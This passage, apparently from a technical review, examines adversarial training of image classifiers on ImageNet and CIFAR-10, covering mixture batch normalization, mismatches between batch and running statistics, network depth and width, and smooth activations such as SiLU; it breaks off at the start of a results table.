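On CIFAR-10, ordinary BN does nearly as well as mixture BN under PGD-10 but collapses under AutoAttack, much as it does on ImageNet. This also happens at ε = 8, so CIFAR-10 may not be an exception. Earlier tests on small datasets may have used attacks too weak to reveal the failure.

At ε = 16, separate scales and shifts do as well as mixture BN, while separate statistics recover less than half of the gain. At ε = 8, however, separate statistics alone recover 92% of the gain under AutoAttack. When Zhang and colleagues switched that network to the clean statistics, it reached 89.2% accuracy on clean images and still had 43.0% under AutoAttack. Their description of the findings as a thorough refutation of the claim about statistics is therefore too strong for ε = 8.

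Separate scales and shifts might also work well even if mixed statistics were the whole problem. In the invented example, two pairs of γ and β undo the bad normalization exactly. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on adversarial images only but normalized them with the mean and variance of clean images, and robust accuracy hardly changed. This shows that the statistics need not match the images, but here too the learned scale and shift may have compensated for the mismatch.

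A network with ordinary BN and an extra penalty gives better evidence. Clean and adversarial images shared the statistics, scale and shift, and Zhang and colleagues penalized differences between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed versions of each image. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 16 rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, slightly higher than with mixture BN, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%. The network used mixed statistics throughout, so they do not rule out robustness. The penalty is similar to logit pairing, which gained only 2.1 points on ImageNet. It is unclear why the penalty worked so much better here, since the dataset, the network and the exact penalty all differ.

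Zhang and colleagues also reexamined the evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the running statistics for 20 channels of a mixture BN network and found larger means and variances for adversarial images. But the two kinds of images had gone through different scales and shifts in earlier layers, which changes the statistics of every later layer. When Zhang and colleagues sent both kinds through the same BN layers, the means and variances were nearly the same. Robust accuracy also depended mainly on the scale and shift. With the adversarial scale and shift, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8 was 46.6% when they recomputed the statistics on clean images and 46.2% when they used adversarial images. With the clean scale and shift, robust accuracy was close to zero for both sets of statistics.

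They then compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, ε = 16, in a normally trained ResNet-18. Both shifted the BN statistics by similar amounts, although the network still classified 86.6% of the noisy images correctly and none of the adversarial ones. By this measure, the gap between the domains looks modest, but the measure is crude, because two sets of features can have the same means and variances and still differ in ways that change the predicted class.

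Zhang and colleagues propose instead that mixed training involves two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, and that each task needs some of its own parameters. To test this, they shared all the BN layers and gave each task its own final linear layer. With the linear layer for robustness, the network had 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 16, which is less than with mixture BN but far more than the 0.5% of the fully shared network.

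This result suggests that the separate parameters can be placed at the very end of the network. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, however, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) used separate BN layers for mildly and heavily distorted training images, and on CIFAR-10 the two sets of BN parameters differed in an early layer and were similar in a deep one. Heavy distortion changes colors and contrast, so it may require different processing near the input, while the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness may arise in later layers.

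### Mixed training without batch statistics

The best evidence for Xie and Yuille's explanation is still their result with group normalization, where the mixed network became robust once it stopped using batch statistics. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) got a different result on ImageNet in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*. They trained ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial images, using an untargeted attack at ε = 4. By the end of training, robust accuracy was close to zero with ordinary BN, and also with group normalization and layer normalization, which both normalize each image by itself. When they gave clean and adversarial images separate scales and shifts, all three networks matched the robust accuracy of mixture BN, which was more than 34%, even though the BN network still used shared batch statistics.

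Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement over group normalization to the attack used for testing, since an untargeted attack is stronger than one with a random target. The training attack may also matter. Rebuffi and colleagues used two steps, while Xie and Yuille used 30. Mixed training with ordinary BN had already lost all its robustness with five steps. Training the group normalization network with 30 steps and testing it with an untargeted attack would distinguish between these explanations.

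Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization on CIFAR-10, again at ε = 16. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

| Network and normalization | Shared scale and shift | Separate scale and shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch (separate statistics too in the last column) | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-18, instance | 1.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-18, layer | 11.8% | 16.9% |
| ResNet-18, group | 14.5% | 18.3% |
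| Vision transformer, layer | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Their tables disagree slightly on mixture BN: some give 22.5% and others 23.1%.

Replacing BN with group normalization removes much of the damage here even with a shared scale and shift, which partly supports Xie and Yuille. But instance normalization, which normalizes each channel of each image separately, barely helps. Layer normalization works fairly well in the ResNet but does not keep the vision transformer robust. The failure can therefore occur without batch statistics.

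Rebuffi and colleagues found the same on ImageNet with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no BN layers. They trained a ViT-B/16 on clean and adversarial images, with all parameters shared between the two. It had 82.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under untargeted PGD-40 at ε = 4.

They then gave each kind of image its own classification token, a vector of 768 learned numbers that enters the network along with the patches. Both kinds shared the remaining parameters, about 86 million. Robust accuracy was 49.9% with the adversarial token, and clean accuracy was 83.6% with the clean token, almost a point above standard training. A weighted average of the two tokens gives a network between these extremes, so a user can choose one compromise for all images.

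Xie and Yuille's practical finding has held up better than their explanation. In most of these experiments, mixed training with ordinary BN gives weak robustness under strong attacks, and separate BN layers help. The exceptions are Xie and Yuille's result at ε = 8, the earlier reports on small datasets and the CIFAR-10 network with the extra penalty. The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8 and with group normalization suggest that mixed statistics probably contribute to the failure in some networks, but the failure can occur without them. At ε = 16, the separate scale and shift seem to be the more important part of mixture BN. The evidence for this comes from a small network on CIFAR-10, because Rebuffi and colleagues worked at ε = 4.

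### Removing batch normalization altogether

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, accepted the two-domain hypothesis and removed the BN layers. Deep ResNets are hard to train without normalization, so the team used a version that standardizes each layer's weights instead of its outputs. They trained on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with equal weight, using PGD-10 at ε = 8.

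After mixed training on clean and adversarial images, ResNet-50 had 74.1% clean accuracy and 22.5% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8 without BN, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% with BN. Removing BN did not produce robustness by itself, since the network without BN had 0% accuracy under PGD after standard training. In the smaller ResNet-26, removing BN raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%, but robust accuracy under PGD-20 only from 10.6% to 12.2%. Replacing BN with instance normalization gave 56.8% and 11.1%.

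Wang and colleagues also compared their ResNet-26 with mixture BN. To avoid choosing between the two sets of BN layers, they ran each image through both and took a weighted average of the outputs. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial layers, mixture BN was about as robust as the network without BN, with 6.3% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's PGD versions at ε = 8, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower, at 57.1%.

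The BN baseline is puzzling, however. Mixed training lowered its clean accuracy by 16.8 points relative to standard training. The drop was only 0.9 points for Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, 0.3 for Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer, and at most 6 for Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Much of the improvement in clean accuracy may therefore come from an unusually poor baseline. Wang and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for a BN network trained only on adversarial images with the same PGD attack at ε = 8. Those figures would show whether removing BN works better than removing the clean images.

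The gain in robustness shrinks under stronger attacks. For ResNet-50, removing BN gained 8.9 points under PGD-20 but only 3.1 (from 6.2% to 9.4%) under a shortened AutoAttack with two of its four attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues also say that removing BN hurts robustness against stronger attacks. The lead under the shortened AutoAttack is small, and robustness is low with or without BN, but the lead is probably not chance, since three runs of the ResNet-26 without BN had a standard deviation of 0.09 points under that attack.

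More recent work has not settled why mixed batches fail. Two papers instead compare networks with and without BN. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that networks became more robust without BN but lost a noticeable amount of test accuracy. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) reports that BN networks often stayed accurate under weak noise on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then lost accuracy more sharply than matched networks without BN as the noise grew.

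*UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) trained one network on five image datasets with separate BN layers for each. It did not use adversarial images or test separate statistics independently of separate scales and shifts. *DisCoPatch* (2025) still attributes BN's poor performance in adversarial settings to the two distributions. No one seems to have repeated the mixed-batch experiment on ImageNet at ε = 16 with AutoAttack.

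### From mixed batches to deeper networks

The failure of mixed training made Xie and Yuille suspect that ResNet-152 was too small. If the network could not learn one representation for clean and adversarial images, it might also underfit adversarial images alone.

The depth runs do not test the first step of this argument, because they contain no clean images. Training ResNet-338 or ResNet-638 on mixed batches with ordinary BN would test it directly, by showing whether robust accuracy under PGD-2000 rises well above 20.9%. Xie and Yuille report no such run.

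The separate tokens in Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer suggest that size was not the main obstacle. The shared parameters could support both behaviors once 768 additional numbers were used to switch between them. Sharing still reduced robust accuracy, from 56.2% when the same transformer trained on adversarial images alone to 49.9% with the adversarial token. A larger network might narrow that gap. But Rebuffi and colleagues recovered 2.3 of the 6.3 points without enlarging the network, by raising the weight of adversarial images in the loss from 50% to 60%, and clean accuracy with the clean token also rose slightly. The failure of mixed training is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-152 underfits adversarial images, even though it led Xie and Yuille to the depth experiment.

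## Batch normalization statistics in training and at test time

Training only on adversarial images avoids mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch. A second problem with batch normalization (BN) remains, because BN uses batch statistics in training but running statistics at test time. If these statistics differ, the network being tested differs slightly from the one trained to resist the attack.

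### The variance mismatch

Xie and Yuille checked whether batch statistics and running statistics differed in a ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images. They picked 20 channels at random from one residual block and plotted the statistics of two random batches next to the running statistics. The means were almost equal, but on some channels the batch variance still differed from the running variance at the end of training. The 20 channels are a small sample from a network with about 150 BN layers.

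A small mismatch between batch and running statistics can have a larger effect on a layer's output than it seems to. Suppose a channel has mean 0, a batch variance of 4 and a running variance of 5, and the layer has learned a scale γ = 1 and a shift β = −1. A value of 3 becomes 3/√4 − 1 = 0.50 in training and 3/√5 − 1 = 0.34 at test time. Every normalized value in the channel is 11% smaller at test time, but the shift stays the same, so this output falls by 32%. If a ReLU follows, it passes values above 2 in training but only values above 2.24 at test time, so it sets some weak features to zero.

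### Possible causes

Xie and Yuille do not explain why the variances fail to settle. One plausible cause is that the running average follows a moving target. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network*, describe the problem for standard training. The running variance is updated as

$$\hat\sigma^{2}_{t} = (1-a)\,\hat\sigma^{2}_{t-1} + a\,\sigma^{2}_{t-1}$$

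where σ² is the batch variance and a is the update factor. Each batch variance comes from a slightly different network, because the weights of the earlier layers change after every batch. In standard training, at least the images stay the same. In adversarial training, PGD computes new perturbations against the latest weights, so the images change too. It is conjecture that this second source of change keeps the variances apart, since Huang and colleagues did not study adversarial training.

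They did isolate the first source. They trained a 20-layer fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images, with all the images in every batch, and tested it on the same images. Training and test error could then differ only because of the BN statistics. The gap was large for the first 30 weight updates but closed as training went on.

Lag in the running average is a doubtful explanation for a mismatch at the end of training. With a typical update factor of 0.1, batches more than 50 updates old make up only about 0.5% of the average. Xie and Yuille's networks went through about 313 updates per epoch, and after epoch 95 the learning rate was a thousandth of its initial value. The running variance should have caught up by then, unless tiny changes in the weights greatly alter the perturbations. Lag should also have affected the means, but they agreed.

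Another possible cause is noise. If a few adversarial images produce very large feature values, they affect the variance more than the mean, because the variance depends on squares. The batch variance would then vary widely from batch to batch. The plot shows only two batches, so it is hard to tell whether the running variance is wrong or whether it is correct and the batch variances are noisy. The training code, from Xie and colleagues, puts 32 images on each GPU. If the BN layers computed their statistics separately on each GPU, as is common, the noise would be even larger.

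### Training with running statistics for the last 10 epochs

Xie and Yuille trained as usual, with batch statistics, for the first 100 epochs, then switched the BN layers to the running statistics for the last 10. They did not try to make the variances agree.

They call these statistics "pre-computed", which suggests that they froze them at the switch. Each BN layer then multiplies a channel by one constant and adds another, and the output for an image no longer depends on the rest of the batch. Training on adversarial images continues for about 3,100 more weight updates. In the example above, the running variance would stay at 5, but γ, β and the other weights could adapt to division by √5, which is also used at test time. The total stays at 110 epochs, so the remedy needs no additional training.

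With adversarial images only, the remedy raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% under targeted PGD-2000 at ε = 16. It also helped both mixture BN networks, by 1.6 points for the ordinary version and 2.8 for the one with logit pairing. Xie and Yuille then repeated the comparison with shorter training attacks, which made 12 settings in all. These are the robust accuracies under PGD-2000 at ε = 16 without and with the remedy:

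| Training attack | Adversarial images only | Mixture BN | Mixture BN with logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-30 | 39.2% → 42.2% | 38.3% → 39.9% | 35.3% → 38.1% |
| PGD-20 | 38.2% → 40.0% | 34.1% → 36.5% | 35.8% → 37.1% |
| PGD-10 | 36.8% → 39.2% | 32.8% → 36.1% | 33.9% → 36.7% |
| PGD-5 | 35.9% → 37.8% | 31.2% → 34.2% | 32.9% → 35.4% |

The gains range from 1.3 to 3.3 points and average 2.4. Much of any single gain could be due to chance, since changing the batch size alone moved robust accuracy by up to 1.4 points. But if the remedy made no difference, all 12 independent comparisons would show a gain only about once in 4,000 times.

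It is less clear that the variance mismatch explains the gain. If wrong variances distorted the features at test time, they should also hurt accuracy on clean images, and the remedy should restore it. But clean accuracy went from 62.3% to 62.1% in the main setting, and it rose in only one of the 12 settings. Robust accuracy in the main setting did not improve under PGD-10 either (52.5% without the remedy, 52.4% with it). It rose by 0.3 points under PGD-20, 2.2 under PGD-100, and 3.0 under both PGD-500 and PGD-2000. So the remedy seems to remove weaknesses that an attack needs many steps to find.

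One explanation, also a conjecture, is that batch statistics dampen the training attack. When perturbations increase a channel's variance across the batch, the BN layer divides by a larger number and cancels part of the increase. At test time the divisor is fixed, so a long attack can push the channel's values beyond their range in training. In the last 10 epochs, the network trains against the attack without this damping.

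To help separate the two explanations, one could freeze all the weights after ordinary training and recompute each layer's mean and variance over many adversarial batches. If that alone recovered the 3 points, the mismatch would be the cause. Xie and Yuille do not report this experiment. Huang and colleagues note that in standard training, statistics recomputed this way usually generalize worse than running averages.

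Xie and Yuille did retrain the BN layers alone for another purpose. Retraining those of the adversarially trained ResNet-152 on clean images for a few epochs raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. But when they retrained the BN layers of an ordinarily trained network on adversarial images, its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%. Retraining BN layers can therefore change accuracy a lot, but it cannot make non-robust filters robust. The remedy started from filters that were already robust and continued to train them, so the filters may account for part of its gain.

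### Batch statistics at test time

The opposite approach is to leave training unchanged and use batch statistics at test time. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, tried this with ordinarily trained networks. Their ImageNet ResNet-18 had 4.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2 with running statistics, but 19.0% when the BN layers used the mean and variance of the attacked test batch. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at ε = 5 rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, though clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. They conclude that running statistics from clean images do not fit attacked images.

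These gains probably overstate the effect. Every image in the test batch was adversarial, so the batch statistics contained information about the attack that would not normally be available for a single prediction. Awais and colleagues also do not specify whether they generated the attack using batch statistics. If they used running statistics, they generated perturbations for a different network from the one they tested.

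The difference between the two kinds of statistics shrank with adversarial training but did not disappear. On CIFAR-10, switching to batch statistics roughly doubled accuracy under PGD after standard training, and increased it by about a relative 30% after training on both clean and adversarial images. This fits Xie and Yuille's finding that a mismatch remains, although their network was trained without clean images.

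Awais and colleagues also proposed a replacement for BN, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the channel's range instead of its standard deviation:

$$y = \frac{x-\mu}{(x_{\max}-x_{\min})^{p}}$$

With p set to 0.2 and the mean and range taken from the test batch, RobustNorm reached 20.5% on ImageNet under the same PGD attack, close to the 19.0% of ordinary BN with batch statistics. Most of its advantage over ordinary BN therefore seems to come from using test-batch statistics, not from the new formula. A second version uses a running mean and reached 18.7%, but it still needs the range of the test batch. Neither version solves the practical problem of classifying one image without relying on others.

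### BN mode during the training attack

Each step of the training attack is a pass through the network that can use either batch statistics ("train mode") or running statistics ("eval mode"). Xie and Yuille do not say which they used before or after the switch at epoch 100.

In train mode, the BN layers usually also add the statistics from every attack pass to the running averages. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) argues that this blurs the running statistics, because most of these passes contain unfinished perturbations. With PGD-10 and an update factor of 0.1, the finished adversarial images would account for only about 15% of the running statistics. But the last few attack steps change the image only slightly, so the blurring may be milder than this figure suggests.

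Pang and colleagues compared the two modes on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with six architectures. Eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points in all six, but changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only −0.3 to +0.2 points. The results were similar with two faster forms of adversarial training. With TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions, eval mode changed robust accuracy by −0.6 to +1.1 points. In the main setup, eval mode lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.8 points when they also softened the training labels and replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function.

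These effects are small compared with those of other training choices. In one of the larger networks, increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%.

Eval mode improved clean accuracy without much effect on robustness, while Xie and Yuille's remedy did nearly the reverse. This is probably because Pang and colleagues used eval mode only in the attack passes. Their weight updates still used batch statistics, so the weights were never trained with the normalization used at test time. If so, the statistics used for the weight updates matter more for robustness than those used for the attack. The two experiments differ in dataset, ε and network size, so this conclusion is tentative.

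### Errors across hundreds of BN layers

With batch statistics, each BN layer corrects the scale of its input, but with running statistics it divides by a fixed constant. If one layer's output is 1% too small, the next layer therefore passes the error on and may add its own. In a plain stack where every BN layer shrank the signal by another 1%, 22% of the signal would remain after 150 layers and only 0.2% after 636.

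Residual networks should be much less sensitive, because the shortcuts carry most of the signal around the BN layers. As a crude model, suppose that the first layer and every block contribute equally to the signal, that a block's output scales with its input, and that its three BN layers together shrink that output by 3%. The signal would then be about 10% too small after the 50 blocks of ResNet-152 and 14% too small after the 212 blocks of ResNet-638. Even these figures assume that all the errors go in the same direction, and random errors would partly cancel.

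In Huang and colleagues' 20-layer MNIST network, trained on at most 1,024 images and tested on all 10,000 test images, the variance mismatch tended to be larger in later layers. It became nearly equal across layers when they replaced every other BN layer with group normalization, which works the same way in training and at test time and so stops errors from passing through.

Their ImageNet results are less clear. Replacing one of the three BN layers in each block with group normalization raised the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 77.4%, but that of ResNet-101 only from 77.7% to 78.2%. If errors built up strongly with depth, the deeper network should have gained more. In the CIFAR-10 results of Awais and colleagues, the gain from switching to batch statistics does not grow steadily with depth either. Accuracy under PGD rose by 23.5 points with 20 layers, 27.0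 with 38 and 26.0 with 50.

ResNets are still sensitive to errors in these statistics. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the running means and variances in six blocks of ResNet-50 by random factors, accuracy fell sharply as the factors moved further from 1. But there is only weak evidence that naturally occurring errors grow with depth in a ResNet, and nobody seems to have measured them in an adversarially trained network with hundreds of layers.

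### The remedy and the gain from depth

The remedy, which changes how the BN layers behave for 10 epochs, raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy under PGD-2000 by 3.0 points. That is more than the 2.4 points gained by going from 152 to 338 layers, though less than the 4.5 gained by going to 638. Comparing a deeper network with the remedy to a ResNet-152 without it would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of depth.

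Xie and Yuille avoided that mistake by using the remedy in every depth run. But they trained no network deeper than ResNet-152 without it, so they did not measure how the two effects interact. If ResNet-638 also gained 3.0 points from the remedy, it would have 43.7% without it, and depth would still add 4.5 points. If it gained 6.0, it would have only 40.7% under ordinary BN, and depth would add just 1.5 points, so someone who repeated the experiment without the remedy might see little benefit from depth. The remedy could instead help deeper networks less.

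The PGD-10 results give some reason to think that depth helps even without the remedy. In ResNet-152, the remedy barely changed accuracy under PGD-10, yet ResNet-638 is 4.8 points more accurate than ResNet-152 under that attack. Unless the remedy affects PGD-10 accuracy only in deeper networks, that difference must come from depth. Xie and colleagues also found that ResNet-152 did better than ResNet-101 under PGD-10 before the remedy existed. But PGD-10 has too few steps to reveal the weaknesses that the remedy removes, so neither result shows how much of the gain from depth would remain under PGD-2000 without the remedy.

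If the weights from epoch 100 still exist, a direct test would not need a complete training run. One could train them for 10 more epochs with batch statistics and compare the result with the published network. For ResNet-338, this would take roughly 1,200 to 1,350 GPU-hours, one eleventh of the estimate for the full run. Without saved weights, one could avoid the mismatch by training a depth series with group normalization, or with networks that have no BN layers, like those of Wang and colleagues, but this would take as much compute as the original experiment.

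## Depth compared with width, image resolution and smoother activations

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared adding layers with widening the network and using larger images. They also tried replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function, which adds no parameters. This made ResNet-50 more robust than tripling its depth did.

### The scaling experiments

All the networks trained for 100 epochs at ε = 4. The training attack was PGD-1, a single step from a random start, so adversarial training took only about 1.5 times as long as standard training. The test attack was untargeted PGD-200 at ε = 4. In the smooth networks, every ReLU became a SiLU, which computes

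$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Far from zero, SiLU is almost the same as ReLU, but near zero it bends gradually instead of having a corner.

| Network | PGD-200, ReLU | PGD-200, SiLU | Clean accuracy, SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224-pixel images | 33.0% | 42.3% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-101 | not given | 45.5% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 39.4% | 46.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNeXt-50, twice as wide | not given | 42.5% | 71.2% |
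| ResNeXt-50, four times as wide | 36.7% | 45.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-50, 299-pixel images | not given | 43.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-50, 380-pixel images | 36.9% | 44.1% | 71.6% |
| ResNeXt-152, four times as wide, 380-pixel images | 46.3% | 51.2% | 78.2% |

With ReLU, tripling the depth from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raises robust accuracy by 6.4 points. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-50 raises it by 9.3 points and increases clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. A ResNet-50 with SiLU is therefore 2.9 points more robust than a ResNet-152 with ReLU.

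With SiLU, tripling the depth gains only 3.7 points, and 3.2 of them come from the increase to 101 layers. The remaining half point could be chance, since each score comes from one run. Xie and Yuille's ReLU networks were still gaining about two points per doubling of blocks beyond 152 layers. But Xie and Yuille trained and tested at ε = 16 with targeted attacks, and the SiLU ResNet-50 loses all its accuracy at ε = 16, so the two sets of networks are very different.

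The wider networks are ResNeXts, which widen only the middle of each block. In the first blocks of the widest ResNeXt-50, the 3×3 convolution has 256 channels instead of 64 but splits them into 32 groups of 8, which removes most of the weights an ungrouped convolution of that width would have. Counted layer by layer, this network has about 48 million parameters, close to the 44.5 million of ResNet-101. With SiLU, the two networks are about equally robust (45.1% and 45.5%). The ResNeXt-50 twice as wide as ResNet-50 has about as many weights per block as ResNet-50 and gains only 0.2 points.

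Larger images made the network more robust with both activation functions, even though they give an attacker more pixels to change. Xie, Tan and colleagues suggest that larger images allow stronger attacks during training and increase the network's capacity. Enlarging the image from 224 to 380 pixels a side multiplies the computation by about 2.9, and tripling the depth increases it by about as much. With SiLU, tripling the depth gains about twice as much as enlarging the image (3.7 points against 1.8), so it is the better use of the computation.

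The gains from depth, width and resolution are nearly additive. With SiLU, the three separate gains sum to 8.3 points, and making all three changes together gains 8.9. With ReLU, the separate gains sum to 14.0 points, and the combined gain is 13.3.

Xie, Tan and colleagues then trained EfficientNets, a family of networks that grow in depth, width and image size together. Robust accuracy rose from 37.6% for the smallest, B0, to 57.0% for B7. The larger L1 reached 58.0%, and 58.6% with longer training and more regularization. SiLU networks can therefore continue to improve well past the 46.0% of ResNet-152, although these results do not isolate the effect of depth. Adversarial training with SiLU also lowered clean accuracy by only 1.9 points for EfficientNet-L1 relative to standard training, compared with 7.1 points for ResNet-50.

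### How ReLU's gradient weakens training

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Adversarial training uses these slopes to compute gradients twice, first to perturb the images and then to update the weights.

The attack computes a gradient at one point and then moves the pixel values by up to 4 levels. During that move, some units' inputs cross zero and their slopes change abruptly, so the starting gradient becomes a poor guide to where the loss is highest. The weight update has a similar problem, because a unit whose input is just below zero passes back no gradient, even though a tiny change in the weights could switch it on.

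To test this explanation, Xie, Tan and colleagues left ReLU in place for computing the network's output but replaced its slope in the gradient computation with that of a smooth function, Parametric Softplus:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{10}\log\left(1+e^{10x}\right), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10x}}$$

ReLU's slope is 0 at an input of −0.1 and 1 at an input of 0.1, while the smooth activation's slope is 0.27 and 0.73 at the same inputs. By ±0.5, the two slopes differ by less than 0.01.

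| Slope used for the attack | Slope used for the weight update | Clean accuracy | PGD-200, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth | ReLU | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU | Smooth | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth | Smooth | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth slope helps more in the weight update, where it raises both robust and clean accuracy and lowers the training loss. Using it in the attack raises robust accuracy by 1.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points, a trade-off that stronger training attacks often produce. The smooth slope makes the attack slightly stronger, lowering an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-1 from 48.7% to 48.0%.

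Additional training computation did little to improve the ReLU network's robust accuracy. Training with two attack steps instead of one raised it by 0.6 points. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 lowered it by 1.8 points, although clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points.

The gradient explanation accounts for only part of SiLU's 9.3-point gain. Smooth slopes alone add 3.9 points. Using Parametric Softplus for the network's output as well adds another 1.8 points, bringing robust accuracy to 38.7%. The last 3.6 points come from replacing Parametric Softplus with SiLU. Both functions are smooth, so something other than smoothness must explain this last gain.

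### Smoothness and curvature

One candidate is curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Its maximum, measured by the second derivative, is 2.5 for Parametric Softplus and 0.5 for SiLU. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that low curvature is what matters. In its experiments, even Leaky ReLU, which has a corner at zero, avoided overfitting to the training attacks when its slopes on either side were similar enough.

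Xie, Tan and colleagues' tests with ELU fit both explanations. ELU equals x for positive inputs and a(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope jumps from a to 1 at zero unless a = 1. ResNet-50 had 41.1% robust accuracy with a = 1, and its accuracy fell steadily as the jump grew. At a = 2, where the slope changes by 1 at zero as it does in ReLU, accuracy was 33.2%, almost the same as ReLU's 33.0%. CELU, a variant with the same range of outputs but no jump, lost only 0.5 points at a = 2.

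Unlike most smooth functions, ReLU outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs, but they also ruled out this difference as the explanation. Their SmoothReLU outputs zero for the same inputs but rises smoothly from zero, and it reached 40.3%. SmoothReLU starts training with a very sharp bend that training can soften, so the curvature explanation holds only if the bend softened a lot.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the highest robustness for activations whose second derivative peaked between 4 and 10, well above SiLU's 0.5, which suggests that lower curvature is not always better. In its CIFAR-10 comparison using ResNet-18, ReLU and the smooth function GELU reached almost the same robust accuracy, 51.4% and 51.7%. The choice of activation mattered much more on ImageNet, so these results may not carry over.

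### How well the activation result holds up

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with GELU in a similar ImageNet setup. GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy at ε = 4 from 32.3% to 40.3% under PGD-100 and from 26.4% to 35.5% under AutoAttack, so the gain is not specific to PGD. The replication is not fully independent, because two of its four authors, Xie and Yuille, also worked on the original study.

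The effect was much smaller in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), where GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy at ε = 4 from 28.1% to 29.6% under the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. Training again used a single-step attack, but the networks started from weights from standard training, and the adversarial training was short. This may have left less for better gradients to improve.

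Smooth activations give mixed results on CIFAR-10. Xie, Tan and colleagues found gains of 0.7 to 2.3 points under AutoAttack for three smooth functions, but SiLU and ELU were worse than ReLU. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU gained about one point and that ReLU remained a good choice. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that, with suitable weight decay, smooth functions mostly did not beat ReLU under basic adversarial training, although SiLU helped under more advanced methods.

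A smooth activation is not enough on its own to improve robustness. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with tanh, which is smooth everywhere, and lost 10 to 20 points of accuracy against a one-step attack. Tanh flattens out for large positive or negative inputs, so its gradients can become very small.

The 9.3-point gain comes from single-step training from scratch on ImageNet, where ReLU seems to do especially badly, so it is probably near the upper end of what a smooth activation can add.

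### How much of the gain from depth is an optimization problem

Adversarial training may fail to produce a robust ResNet-50 because the network is too small or because training does not find the right weights. The experiment with smooth slopes shows that training can miss better weights. The resulting network still uses ReLU and is the same size as the baseline, so an ordinary ResNet-50 can reach 36.9% robust accuracy, but ordinary adversarial training reached only 33.0%. This 3.9-point difference is 61% of the gain from tripling the depth.

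Extra layers may not recover those same points. If they do, depth should help less once training improves, and the gain from depth did fall from 6.4 points with ReLU to 3.7 with SiLU. By this estimate, about 40% of the gain with ReLU made up for poor training. The estimate is rough because it depends on four single runs, and a one-point error in any of them could shift it to between 27% and 58%.

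The gains from width and larger images also fell, from 3.7 to 2.8 points and from 3.9 to 1.8 points respectively. So SiLU seems to replace some of the benefit of size in general, not just of depth. Improvements may also be harder to get from a higher starting point.

It is unclear how far this applies to the series from 152 to 638 layers. Xie and Yuille trained with PGD-30, which recomputes the gradient after every small step, so abrupt changes in slope should weaken the attack much less. But the gradients for their weight updates still passed through ReLU, and smooth slopes helped most in the weight update. Repeating part of the series with SiLU, say at 152 and 338 layers, would show whether the later gains also shrink, but nobody seems to have done this.

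### From 50 to 152 layers under other recipes

Three other sets of experiments cover the same depths. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) saved computation by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and by training on each batch four times in a row. Its three networks are the ones on HyperAI's leaderboard, and the details missing there are ε = 4 and 100 attack steps. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) includes a baseline trained with the same attack as Xie and Yuille's networks, PGD-30 at ε = 16.

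*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) used PGD-3 at ε = 4 with heavy image distortion, label smoothing and weight averaging. It measured robust accuracy on 1,000 validation images. It also reports the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained ResNets, most of them off-the-shelf.

| Experiment | Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Gain in points | Errors removed |
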